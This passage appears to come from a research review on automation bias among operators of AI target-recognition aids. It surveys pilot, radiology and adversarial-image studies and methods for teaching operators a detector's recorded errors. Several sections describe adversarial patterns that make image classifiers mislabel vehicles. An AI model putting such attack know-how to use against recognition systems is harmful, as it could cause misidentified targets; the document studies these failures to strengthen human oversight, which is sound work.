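|---|---|---|
| Related emergency: landed on the runway | 9 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Related emergency: average throttle on the good engine at 80 knots | 19% | 56% |
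| Related emergency: average time to name the engine failure | 22 seconds | 21 seconds |
| Related emergency: average time to name the rudder failure | 11 seconds | 24 seconds |
| Unrelated emergency: average time to name the faulty instrument | 118 seconds | 136 seconds |

The difference in landings is large enough to be convincing even with ten pilots in each group. Four of the pilots whose practice had been predictable lost control in the air, and three reacted to the roll by adding power. Both groups had practised the same kinds of failure for about the same time. The pilots with varied practice had apparently learned how power, speed and control affect one another, and could use that knowledge in a landing nobody had rehearsed.

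With the faulty instrument, knowledge of uneven power was no use, and the difference between the groups was not significant. This result is often easy to overread. Nine pilots in each group gave usable times, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference in their averages is:

17.9 ± 2.12 × 15.4 seconds

Here 15.4 is the standard error of the difference and 2.12 is the multiplier for a sample of this size. The interval runs from about −15 to +51 seconds, so varied practice may have made pilots as much as about 50 seconds faster on a completely unrelated problem, or as much as about 15 seconds slower. The experiment is good evidence that varied practice helps with the related emergency, but it does not settle whether the benefit extends to unrelated problems.

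The times in the table also limit what the experiment can show about recognition aids. The groups did not differ significantly in how quickly they named either failure in the related emergency, and the averages leave out pilots who never named the failure. All the pilots said afterwards that they had noticed the aircraft becoming harder to control. Varied practice had improved how they responded to a problem that was already obvious to them.

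*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, a 2026 study, used sudden, loud or threatening events to startle pilots and rare or hard-to-explain events to surprise them. A wrong label on a screen is neither loud nor sudden, and it can surprise an operator only after she notices that it is wrong. Experiments on pilots are therefore most relevant to what she does next, when she must decide which sensor to consult and whether to keep using the aid. The process control experiments are a better guide to whether she will notice the error.

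### Whether training can prevent automation bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, gives less reason for optimism than these experiments. It concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias, that simple practice cannot overcome complacency, and that experts are subject to both. Parasuraman and Manzey trace the problem largely to attention. Complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with monitoring the automation. On this account, training can change how people divide their attention but cannot increase the amount they have.

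Yet Manzey also helped find that experiencing a single failure reduced errors the next time by more than three quarters. In the same year as the review, he and his colleagues wrote that direct experience of failures might be an effective countermeasure. The two positions are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate", since two of the 44 students who had experienced a failure (4.5%) still followed the wrong diagnosis. The same error rate among weapon operators could be a good reason to run the course and still be far too high for a crew to strike on the aid's recommendation alone.

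The students also had to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and, at unpredictable moments, click on a symbol as quickly as possible. Practice therefore helped under a moderate workload. It may help less when an operator is also listening to the radio, following a person through a crowd and preparing a report.

Training without practice on failures has a weaker record. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They diagnosed six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Some received suggestions without errors, and others received suggestions into which the researchers had put serious mistakes. The second group scored significantly lower for diagnostic reasoning, NEJM Clinician reported. The course therefore did not fully protect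 them, but because all 44 had taken it, the trial cannot show whether they would have done even worse without it.

The study of West Point cadets that Defense One reported seems more encouraging, and its task was much closer to target recognition. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, showed 236 cadets a series of aircraft and asked whether each was friendly or hostile. The cadets had seven or ten seconds to judge from the shape of the wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of cases, compared with 23% among 702 members of the public of similar age and education. They did so nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, whereas this made almost no difference to the public.

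Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the academy's training made the difference. Their data suggest that the cadets may have resisted bad advice mainly because they were better at recognising aircraft. In the practice rounds, before anyone received advice, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public 52%, which is hardly better than chance when there are only two possible answers. People who are guessing have a good reason to accept advice, even if some of it turns out to be wrong. If skill explains the difference, ordinary recognition practice without an aid could protect operators against errors that no trainer has thought of.

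Recent research has added more evidence about automation bias than about how to train people out of it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the bias persists with new AI tools, and that its strength appears to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have published a replication of the main comparisons between kinds of practice, in the spacecraft simulation and in the light aircraft.

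### From process control to target images

These experiments differ from target recognition in ways that could make practice either more or less effective. In the spacecraft simulation, the readings always clearly contradicted a wrong diagnosis, and the students had already learned to diagnose every fault by hand. An operator looking at a blurred vehicle may find nothing that shows whether the aid's label is correct. The label can also influence what she thinks she sees, which seems less likely with a number on a gauge.

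An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues suggests how strong that influence can be. They asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists classified only 19.8% of the images correctly and the most experienced 45.5%. With correct suggestions, radiologists at all levels of experience scored about 80%, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 study, reports a smaller effect, with wrong AI feedback lowering accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In both studies, experience with the task reduced the harm but did not remove it.

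*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) provides some support for the view that automation bias is mainly a problem of students and paid volunteers, although the radiologists' errors are hard to reconcile with it. The survey identifies four studies that found no automation bias, and all four gave experts a task from their own work. Three others with suitable experts and tasks found only weak evidence of it. The survey suggests that many participants in other studies had no incentive to check the AI's answers properly. Weapon operators have a strong incentive, so engineering students' error rates may overstate theirs. Studies of students could also overstate the benefit of practice, because people who already check carefully have less room to improve.

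The samples are also too small to measure moderate effects. Suppose untrained operators accept 20% of wrong labels, and a course reduces this to 10%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need roughly this many operators in each group:

n = 7.84 × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9] / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

The figure 7.84 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 80% chance of detection. The calculation assumes one wrong label per operator. Reichenbach and colleagues had 44 people in each condition, and most of the other training experiments had 10 to 15. Experiments of that size can detect large benefits, but they can't show that a kind of practice has no effect.

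The longest interval between practice and test in any of these experiments was a week. An operator might complete a course in spring and meet her first serious recognition error in autumn, after thousands of correct labels. People kept checking over two hours, which is encouraging but weak evidence that they would still check months later.

In the practice sessions with missed faults, Bahner and colleagues had the students record every fault. The experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how many they had detected, so everyone found out that the aid had failed. An operator in service who accepts a wrong label may never learn of it, so experience in the field is a poor substitute for simulator training, where the trainer knows the right answer.

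### What carries over to a new recognition error

The experiments support limited transfer. Practising one failure helps people handle another if both call for the same understanding and response. Students who had met one wrong diagnosis were ready for another, and pilots who had learned how uneven power affects an aircraft could handle a new combination of failures. But students who had practised watching for missed faults gained nothing when they had to verify a diagnosis, because verifying required looking up different information at a different time.

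The common principle for catching wrong labels, whether caused by dust or gravel, would be for operators to identify the vehicle from its features before accepting the aid's label.

However, the trainee may learn something narrower. If every wrong label in a course comes with dust, a trainee who checks the vehicle only when there is dust will do as well as one who always checks, with less effort. Dust then becomes a shortcut feature for the operator, as gravel was for the network. The remedy is similar too. Besides varying the apparent causes, the trainer can show plenty of correct labels in dust, so that dust no longer predicts an error.

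Operators need separate practice in searching for missed carriers and in doubting the remaining labels when errors occur together, because checking labels one by one does not teach either skill.

Transfer is most difficult with radar images. An operator who cannot tell one vehicle from another in the image has no independent answer to compare with the system's label, whatever failures she has practised. She can still learn to consult a second sensor, but in the spacecraft experiments people looked closely at the evidence against a diagnosis only after they suspected it was wrong.

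## Whether people can foresee or catch a network's errors

A trainer who looks through a set of drone images might be able to predict which ones the aid will mislabel. She might also be able to predict the wrong label, such as "truck" or "fishing boat". Either ability would help her write realistic scripts. An operator could manage without both if he noticed wrong labels on his screen. Psychologists have tested these abilities separately, mostly with online volunteers and everyday pictures, and people are better at some than at others.

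### Which images the network will get wrong

In *When will AI misclassify?* (2023), Nartker, Zhou and Firestone tested whether people with no special knowledge can foresee a network's failures on unaltered photographs. They used natural adversarial examples, the kind of photograph that makes up ImageNet-A. For example, networks may misclassify a bird casting a shadow as a sundial, or a straw beach umbrella as a broom. In the first of five experiments, people accurately predicted which photographs networks would misclassify, and in the next three they predicted how. They had only two options in these experiments, but they could still anticipate errors in the fifth, when the photographs appeared one at a time in a continuous stream.

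The researchers suggest that people can sense how hard an image is to classify. This seems to contradict Rathkopf and Heinrichs, who think that strange errors are practically impossible to anticipate. But the cause of a strange error is by definition something that people overlook or dismiss. Calling a bird a sundial is absurd, but it isn't strange in this sense, because the shadow is in plain view and people apparently realised that it could matter. The experiments therefore show that people can foresee some absurd errors, and that fewer absurd errors are strange than one might think.

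Doing better than chance may still not help an operator much, because a good aid seldom fails. Suppose she suspects 70% of the images that the aid gets wrong, but also 30% of those it gets right. If half of all images were failures, 70% of her suspicions would be correct. If the aid is wrong on only 5% of images, the share is:

(0.05 × 0.7) / (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 0.11

She would check 32 of every hundred images and find three or four of the five errors. Checking 32 at random would find one or two, so her intuition helps, but eight of every nine suspicions would be false alarms. An operator who is also searching a street for a person might soon stop acting on such suspicions.

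Operators also form expectations from answers they have already seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan showed participants the answer to one question and asked whether the same respondent would get another question right. In one version, limited to two kinds of task, the answers came from both humans and language models, without labels. Participants' confidence matched the respondent's later performance better for humans than for language models. They could not have applied a special rule to machines, because they did not know when they were judging one. They probably expected every respondent to succeed and fail in a human pattern, which the models did not follow.

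The title of Mueller's *Cognitive Anthropomorphism of AI* (2020) refers to the assumption that an image classifier works as people do. In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images* (2021), Folke, Li and colleagues tried to disrupt this assumption with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the network, and with sets of examples. Each kind of explanation helped people catch the network's errors, but the benefits were not additive when people saw both.

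Explanations can also make people worse at predicting a network's errors. *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?* (2020) describes two experiments in which online workers tried to guess the wrong label that a classifier gave a photograph. In the second, they were right 73% of the time when they saw only the photograph and 63% when they also saw a visual explanation. The first experiment's results were in the same direction. A trainer therefore can't assume that visual explanations such as saliency maps will improve her scripts or her trainees' judgement.

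### What people conclude from an error

An absurd error may also change how people use an aid afterwards. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) expected errors on easy tasks to discourage people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard ones. The tool turned written instructions into diagrams of linked boxes. Each of 577 American adults watched ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants could then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves and earning 50 cents each time it succeeded.

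The bids measure reliance in money. A participant who is indifferent to risk and thinks the tool will succeed with probability p should be willing to pay up to:

bid = p × $0.50

More errors reduced reliance only slightly. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. Under the formula, those bids correspond to expected success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%, while the tool had succeeded in 90%, 70% and 50% of the demonstrations. Some participants may have doubted their own instructions or disliked gambling, which would explain why the 54% figure is so low. It is harder to explain why a 40-point fall in the success rate lowered expectations by only 12 points, especially since everyone had seen a summary of the results.

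The kind of error made no significant difference to the bids. People who had seen failures on easy diagrams bid 23 cents on average, and people who had seen failures on hard ones bid 25 cents (p = .16). The experiment can't rule out a real difference of three or four cents, which would be as large as the effect of two additional errors. Errors on easy diagrams did leave people with significantly lower general expectations of AI than errors on hard ones did. In an exploratory analysis, five errors on easy diagrams also lowered the bids of people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI.

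Anthis and colleagues explain the result by separating two properties of a failure pattern: alignment, which is how well the pattern matches what people already expect, and clarity, which is how certain people are about what the tool can and can't do. A pattern that matches expectations becomes clear after a few examples. An unexpected pattern can also become clear if it is conspicuous or people have enough experience with it. Either way, the tool doesn't have to resemble a person. A calculator is superb at arithmetic and can't hold a conversation, but people use it without hesitation because they know what it will do.

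In the diagram experiment, failures on easy tasks were unexpected, but their pattern was probably about as clear as that of failures on hard tasks, because the tasks ran in order of difficulty and all the failures were at one end. If a recognition aid fails in dust, the pattern is both expected and clear. If it fails on vehicles on railway wagons, the pattern is unexpected, but an operator who knows about it can plan around it. If it fails on an unfamiliar type of soil, its failures may seem random. Anthis and colleagues did not test failures that seem random, although they predict that an unclear pattern would reduce reliance more than an unexpected one.

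Earlier experiments on target detection, which is much closer to a weapon operator's work, found that easy errors did matter. People worked with an automated aid that erred either only on difficult targets or also on targets they could easily find themselves. Those who saw easy errors trusted the aid less and disagreed with it more on difficult targets, so their overall performance was worse. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

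The choices people had may explain the difference. In the detection task they could reject the aid and trust their own eyes, but in the diagram task they had to use the tool or give up the reward. The two sets of results are more consistent on beliefs than on behaviour. Anthis and colleagues also cite work by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Raux and Dreyfuss, who found that people thought a system less accurate when it failed on easy tasks.

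The size of the effect is uncertain. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), people tried to recognise an image alone, then saw an aid's recommendation and gave a final answer. When the aid was wrong, trust fell only marginally more among people whose first answer had been right. It fell clearly more when the final answer was also wrong. An operator who catches an absurd label before it does any harm may therefore forgive it quite easily.

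If an operator sees the aid call a carrier a fishing boat in broad daylight and loses trust in it, she may later reject its correct label for a blurred vehicle at long range, where she needs the help.

### Which wrong label the network will give

Some adversarial images are abstract patterns or fields of coloured dots that look like nothing to most people, but that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. The researchers who made a well-known set of these images described some as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested that claim in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. In eight online experiments with 1,800 people, they told participants that a machine sometimes "gives surprising answers" and asked most of them to guess the machine's label for each image.

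In the first experiment, people saw 48 abstract patterns, each with two labels below it. One was the network's label for that pattern, and the other was picked at random from its labels for the remaining 47. People chose the network's label 74% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. For most of the other experiments, Zhou and Firestone reported the share of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. That share was usually between 80% and 90%.

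In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) reanalysed the data to calculate how often people agreed with the network on average.

| Images and choices | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns: network's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: network's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns: 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
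| Abstract patterns: 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Coloured static: match one of eight images to a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits: nine possible answers | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a pattern in one corner: two labels | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an adversarial surface: two labels | 59.6% | 50% |

The same results look very different under the two measures. With 48 labels, someone choosing labels at random would match the network on one image in 48 on average, so anyone who matched it on two counted as above chance. When asked to guess the network's answer, 88% of people scored above chance, but Dujmović and colleagues calculate that about 45% would have done so by choosing at random. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on at least half of the images.

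The results for 3D objects are probably the most relevant to a patterned sheet on a vehicle. In one example, a network classified an orange as a power drill because of its surface texture. When people had only two labels to choose from, they picked the network's answer about 60% of the time. They did better with patterns in the corner of a photograph, perhaps because such a pattern can look like a tiny picture of the object in the network's label.

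Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments of their own. In the first, they showed people ten of the abstract patterns and asked them to choose among four labels for each, one of which was the network's. Guessing would have matched the network 25% of the time. For half the participants, the other three labels came at random from the set of 48, and people chose the network's label 49.8% of the time. For the other half, the researchers picked other labels that shared a visible feature with the pattern, and people chose the network's label 28.5% of the time.

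The network labelled one of the patterns, which contained a bright orange curve, "volcano". That label is the obvious choice if the alternatives are labels such as "penguin" or "computer keyboard", because only a volcano suggests something orange and glowing. The curve doesn't help if the alternatives are "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which can also suggest something that glows.

A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose a person finds a useful feature in a share q of the images and guesses on the rest. Suppose also that the feature rules out all three random labels but none of the similar ones. Her expected agreement is:

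with random labels: q + (1 − q)/4

with similar labels: q/4 + (1 − q)/4 = 1/4

A q of only 0.33 is enough to reach 49.8% with random labels. Someone who notices a colour or a curve in one image out of three can therefore score twice as well as chance without any idea why the network chose a volcano over a table lamp. With similar labels, the model predicts 25%, close to what Dujmović and colleagues found. The network, however, assigned more than 99% confidence to "volcano" with all thousand of its labels available, including the similar ones.

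The researchers chose the similar labels themselves, so they may have made the task unusually hard. Zhou and Firestone had used a more neutral test, the network's second choice, and people still preferred its first choice 61.6% of the time. Dujmović and colleagues reply that a network with 99% of its confidence in one label has almost none left for the second, so its second choice need not be a difficult alternative for a person. Similar labels are still the better guide to target recognition, because the carriers, trucks, tanks and buses that an aid has to tell apart are nearly all large boxes with wheels or tracks.

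Agreement between people and the network depended as much on the choice of images as on the choice of labels. For each of ten objects, Dujmović and colleagues took five patterns that all fooled the network and had a separate group of people pick the ones that looked most and least like the object. People shown the most similar patterns agreed with the network far more often than chance, and people shown the least similar agreed less often than chance, although the network's confidence was the same for both. When the researchers generated new images of coloured static, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any image.

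They also tried 20 patterns that fooled nearly all of ten networks. With similar labels to choose from, a person and a network agreed only about 10% of the time, while two networks agreed more than 90% of the time. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) reports a milder version of this difference in ordinary classification. MIT News describes a similar result from MIT research that used a different method. Networks generated images that they responded to as they did to a natural image, such as a picture of a bear, but most of the generated images were unrecognisable to people.

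Firestone reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal and defended his earlier work with Zhou. He argued that they had claimed only that the images were not totally unrecognisable. He gave the analogy of a diet on which 95% of people lose some weight, which nobody could call completely ineffective even if most of them lose very little. This defends their conclusion well, and average agreement was above chance in all eight of their experiments. But a trainer needs to know how often her guess will be right, and the average is a better measure of that.

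The trainer also has a harder task than the volunteers, whose choices included the network's answer. She has an image of a carrier and a blank script, and must think of the wrong label herself. Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably could not name the label without some idea of the options. They also doubt that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered photograph of a panda, but they consider such faint patterns less dangerous in practice because rotating the image slightly usually removes the effect.

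Zhou and Firestone suggest that training might help. In the experiment with coloured static, people did better at the end than at the beginning. But all eight images stayed on the screen throughout, so people may have improved by ruling out images they had already used. This is too little evidence to justify a course in guessing a network's labels.

A trainer is likely to guess a network's errors best when the vehicle resembles something else, as a straw umbrella resembles a broom. If a carrier were covered in an adversarial pattern, whatever wrong label she scripted would seldom match the network's.

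### Whether a radical error is easy to catch

An operator doesn't need to foresee an error that is obvious enough to spot at once. This argument has some general support, because people and networks tend to make different mistakes. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* also reports that suitable combinations of a person and a network classified images significantly better than any pair of networks.

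For the argument to work, the operator must look at the vehicle, recognise it and then reject the label. The chance of catching the error is the product of three probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous step has succeeded:

P(catch) = P(look) × P(recognise) × P(reject)

Suppose the operator looks closely at half of the boxes. If the aid has called the carrier a truck, he might recognise it 60% of the time and then reject the label 80% of the time, so he catches 24% of such errors. If the aid has called it a fishing boat, both figures might be 98%, so he catches 48%. He catches the absurd error twice as often, but he still misses it whenever he doesn't look closely.

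An absurd label can prompt the operator to look at the vehicle. If the aid reports a "fishing boat" in the middle of a desert, the label is suspicious before he has seen the vehicle. But if it labels a school bus "armoured carrier", the error is just as radical and doesn't look odd, because that is the label he expects to find on his screen.

Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, provide some of the best evidence on how often people look. The researchers, at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, asked online volunteers to search cloudy grey images for a T with a centred crossbar among similar shapes with an off-centre one. Without aid, 37 people found about 74% of the Ts. In the next experiment, 208 others saw blue detection boxes that supposedly came from a machine learning model and were right on 50% to 95%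 of the images. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the boxes might be wrong.

People could easily catch false alarms just by looking inside the box, and nearly everyone did so when the aid was often wrong. When it was right 95% of the time, they accepted significantly more false boxes than when it was right half the time, apparently because they had stopped checking.

Missed targets were much harder to catch. People found fewer than 70% of the Ts that the aid failed to mark, at every level of the aid's accuracy, and they did worse than people who had worked without an aid. A third experiment, with 587 participants, confirmed that misses were harder to catch than false alarms even when the aid made only one kind of error. Matzen and colleagues also cite research on mammograms, in which computer marks help viewers find cancers but leave them very likely to overlook any the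 computer has not marked.

These results matter for radical errors because software can turn such an error into a miss. If the software shows boxes only for military vehicles, a carrier that the network has labelled "fishing boat" gets no box. The operator never sees the absurd label and has to find the carrier in an unmarked part of the scene.

Instructions can help a little. Matzen and colleagues told some participants that images without a T were the most important to classify correctly. This drew attention to the images without boxes, and people found more of the Ts that the aid had missed. Beliefs about the aid also seemed to matter. When the aid was right only half the time, people who overestimated its accuracy responded correctly to 67% of its errors, compared with 85% for people who estimated it correctly. The groups were small, though, and people who searched carefully may have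 noticed more errors and so made better estimates.

The Sandia participants were not image analysts, and the researchers scripted the aid's errors to control the error rate. A crossbar slightly off centre is also a subtle difference, more like the difference between two trucks than between a carrier and a boat. The experiments are therefore better evidence about whether people check the aid than about whether people who check would recognise a radical error.

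People need time to recognize objects even in a clear camera image. In the experiment on unusual poses, they took about two seconds to reach nearly perfect accuracy, and MIT News' *Image recognition accuracy* describes research into why some images take people longer than others. When people see an image only very briefly, they also become slightly vulnerable to the patterns that fool networks. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) tested this by flashing altered photographs for less than a tenth of a second. According to Dujmović and colleagues, the alterations reduced people's accuracy by less than 10%.

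Google DeepMind (2024) found that even very faint patterns can influence how people judge photographs. Participants saw two copies of a photograph and had to say, for example, which looked more like a cat. More than half the time, they chose the copy with a pattern designed to make a network see a cat. The patterns affected people much less than they affected networks, and an operator is unlikely to mistake a carrier for a boat because of them. Lack of time is more likely to matter because it stops him from looking at all.

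An explanation meant to expose a network's mistakes can also lead some people to make the same mistakes. In *Won't You See My Neighbor?*, Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022) asked people to predict whether a classifier would label an image correctly. They also showed some participants other images that the classifier treated as similar. Those participants identified 98.9% of the images correctly themselves before seeing the similar images and 92.4% afterwards, while a group without the extra images stayed at about 98%. On one image, only 56% of the people who had seen the similar images were right, compared with 99% of those who had not.

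Radar weakens the argument further. A vehicle can appear on radar as a cluster of bright points, and someone looking at it may have no more reason to reject "fishing boat" than "truck". A trained analyst could rule out a boat from the object's size or its position on land, but she would have to know the scale and have time to measure. She would find it much harder to reject "armoured carrier" for a bus of about the same length.

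Many displays show no image, and a commander may see only a symbol on a map, with a label from an aid that has processed hours of video. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017), which studied how well people predict the failures of a program that answers questions about pictures, says that people who can see a picture may still want the program's answer because they don't know it themselves or have far too much footage to watch. Those are good reasons to use an aid, but they also leave the person with nothing to compare its answer with. A commander who sees the label "armoured carrier" at a crossroads would have to call up the video to find out that the vehicle is a school bus, and nothing about the symbol would prompt him to do so.

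## Training on errors recorded from the model itself

People seldom guess correctly which wrong label a network will give, but its developers can find out by running it. A trainer who wants to replay the network's errors for operators needs a large supply of images, a reliable record of what each one shows, and a way to choose a few dozen cases that will still help when an operator sees a different image.

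### Collecting and sorting the errors

The developers start with images that the model did not see in training. These should come from different places and days than the training images, since the model will make few errors in places it was trained on. The developers also need to know what each image shows. An army can log the positions of its own vehicles, but it may have to rely on an analyst's judgement to identify an enemy's, and some of the recorded errors will then be the analyst's rather than the model's. Rendered images avoid this problem because the simulator has a list of every object in the scene.

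Next, the developers run the version of the model that operators will use, with the same display threshold, and compare its boxes with the true list. They save every false alarm, miss and wrong label, together with the confidence score and the frames before and after, which show whether the label changes as the drone moves. They should also save correct outputs from similar scenes, because a trainee who sees only errors from railway yards can't learn how often the aid is right there.

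The developers then group the errors by trigger. If the model mislabels armoured carriers on railway wagons, the cause may be the wagon, the rails or the chains across the hull. In a rendered scene, they can remove the chains, run the model again and see whether the label changes. They can also run the model on the background alone to see whether that is enough for it to pick a class.

Some errors on rendered images come from the rendering. Suppose the model mislabels 40 of 100 rendered carriers on wagons and 5 of 100 on roads. If the counts for photographs of real carriers are 35 and 5, the wagon does trigger the error. If they are 6 and 5, the model is probably reacting to the way the software draws metal or shadow, and the trainer should leave the case out.

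To choose among the remaining groups, she can use coverage and error ratio, the measures that Stringham and colleagues propose. She also has to consider what an operator could do about each error. In most cases, he should be able to find evidence by zooming in or switching sensors. In a few, nothing on the screen should be enough to decide the label, so that he practises leaving it undecided.

Finally, she reserves some triggers for the test, because reserving individual images is not enough. If carriers on wagons appear in both practice and the test, trainees may score well only because they remember the wagons, much as a network can score well by recognizing a parking place.

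### Errors too rare to collect

Many triggers will produce very few recorded errors. A model that is wrong on 2% of 10,000 images makes 200 errors. If 5% of those errors involve railway wagons, the developers have ten to work with, and several may show the same carrier.

Other triggers will supply none. If an error never occurs in n independent images, the highest rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution of:

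(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 3,000 images, p is about 0.001. The wagon errors occur at this rate, ten in 10,000, so developers who tested 3,000 images would have about a one in twenty chance of seeing none. Drones that label 5,000 vehicles a day would make about five such errors daily.

The calculation also assumes that the images are independent. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 3,000 frames in 100 seconds, but if they all show the same two trucks, they provide little more evidence than two photographs.

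Rendering helps once the developers suspect a trigger, because they can produce a thousand images of it overnight, for example of carriers on wagons. They can look for unsuspected triggers by combining vehicles, soils, angles and weather at random, but only with vehicles and soils that somebody has modelled. They can also design adversarial patterns against their own model and record its errors, but an enemy's pattern may look different and cause a different error.

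### A program that finds and describes groups

An analyst can sort 200 errors by hand but needs software to sort 20,000. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a program called IntegrAI, which looks for groups of images on which people should change how they use an aid. It considers people's habits as well as the model's errors, because people don't need a lesson about images on which the aid fails if they all ignore it there already.

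For their main experiment, the researchers first had 25 people look for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with and without help from an object detector called Faster R-CNN. This gave them a record of when people used the detector and when they should have. Another network turned each photograph into a list of numbers, so that photographs people would describe in similar words received similar numbers. IntegrAI then draws a boundary around neighbouring photographs. A photograph belongs to the group if:

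‖w ∘ (e − c)‖ < γ

Here e is the list of numbers for the photograph and the aid's output, c is the centre of the group and γ is its radius. The weights w multiply each number separately, so the program can ignore features that do not matter, and the double bars stand for distance. The program adjusts c, w and γ to make the gain as large as possible:

gain = errors under people's present habit − errors under the new rule

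If people made 30 mistakes on 100 night photographs when they ignored the aid, but would have made 12 by following it, the rule "use the aid here" has a gain of 18. The program also avoids groups that are very small, very large or too mixed for one rule.

A language model then writes a description of each group from captions of 15 photographs inside the group and five outside it. The program finds the outside photograph that fits the description best and the inside one that fits it worst, adds both to the examples and requests a new description. In one case, the first description was of a highway at night in clear, rainy or snowy weather. After two more rounds, the description also said that the highway was uncongested. The captions had not mentioned this, because they referred to cars only when some were present.

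This program might miss the strangest errors of a recognition aid, because its numbers and captions represent what people mention when they describe a picture, and those errors depend on something people overlook. It might also miss errors with rare triggers, since Mozannar and colleagues set the minimum size of a group in their tests at 1% of the images, which would be 100 in a collection of 10,000.

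In a test with simulated people and a simulated aid, the researchers also checked whether IntegrAI could recover groups that they had defined themselves. On road photographs, it scored 0.02 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and three rival methods scored between 0.01 and 0.05. A group can therefore be useful for teaching without matching the real pattern of errors, so developers should test a suspected trigger in rendered scenes before they present it to operators as a cause.

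Stringham and colleagues had similar difficulty with language models. They knew from the labels on their test questions where each model was weak, and checked whether four automated methods could find the same weak areas. The simplest method, which gave a language model all the errors and asked what they had in common, came close to finding them, but IntegrAI did not. Finding a single weak area was no easier than finding five.

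### Lessons based on a real detector's errors

Mozannar and colleagues turned the groups they found into lessons. In each lesson, the participant judged a photograph, learned whether she and the aid had been right, and then read a description of the wider group with accuracy figures, a recommendation and more photographs to browse. At the end she repeated the lessons she had got wrong. Each version of the experiment had 50 participants, who then judged 20 photographs. The researchers also ran a similar experiment with multiple-choice questions and answers from GPT-3.5.

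| | Traffic lights | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| After lessons, with recommendations on screen | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations on screen only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 percentage points, a significant difference after correction for multiple tests (p = .042). Participants also became faster, taking 5.9 seconds per photograph instead of 7.8. This is the most encouraging result for training on recorded errors, because the mistakes were ones a real detector had made on the photographs.

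It is less clear that the content of the lessons made the difference. Another group received feedback on examples from a rival method, without descriptions, and reached 80.4%. Mozannar and colleagues note that this group did not improve significantly over people without lessons. But the two kinds of lesson differed by only 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the descriptions may have added little to practice with feedback. Participants also pressed the button to accept the aid's answer more often after the lessons, in 25.5% of cases instead of 16.5%, so they may have gained as much from learning when to use the detector as from learning when to doubt it.

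The lessons had no effect on the multiple-choice questions. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5's explanations had already shown when its answers were uncertain. Stringham and colleagues suggest instead that a person may correctly distrust an answer and still not know the right one. Similarly, an operator could know that the aid is weak on radar images from a steep angle but be unable to identify the vehicle herself. When Stringham's team measured whether people could anticipate a model's errors, teaching helped.

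### Drawing the right lesson from examples

An earlier experiment shows why descriptions might be needed. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021), people answered questions about short passages of text and could let an AI answer instead. The AI was always right on some topics, such as music or football, and always wrong on others. Participants in the teaching group worked through nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, two contrasting examples and a list of typical words, and wrote down a rule about when to use the AI.

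Each group had 50 people. The overall score, which measures how many words an answer shares with the correct one, was almost the same with teaching (58.2) as without (57.6), although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it. Taught participants did better on the questions they chose to answer themselves but worse on those they handed to the AI.

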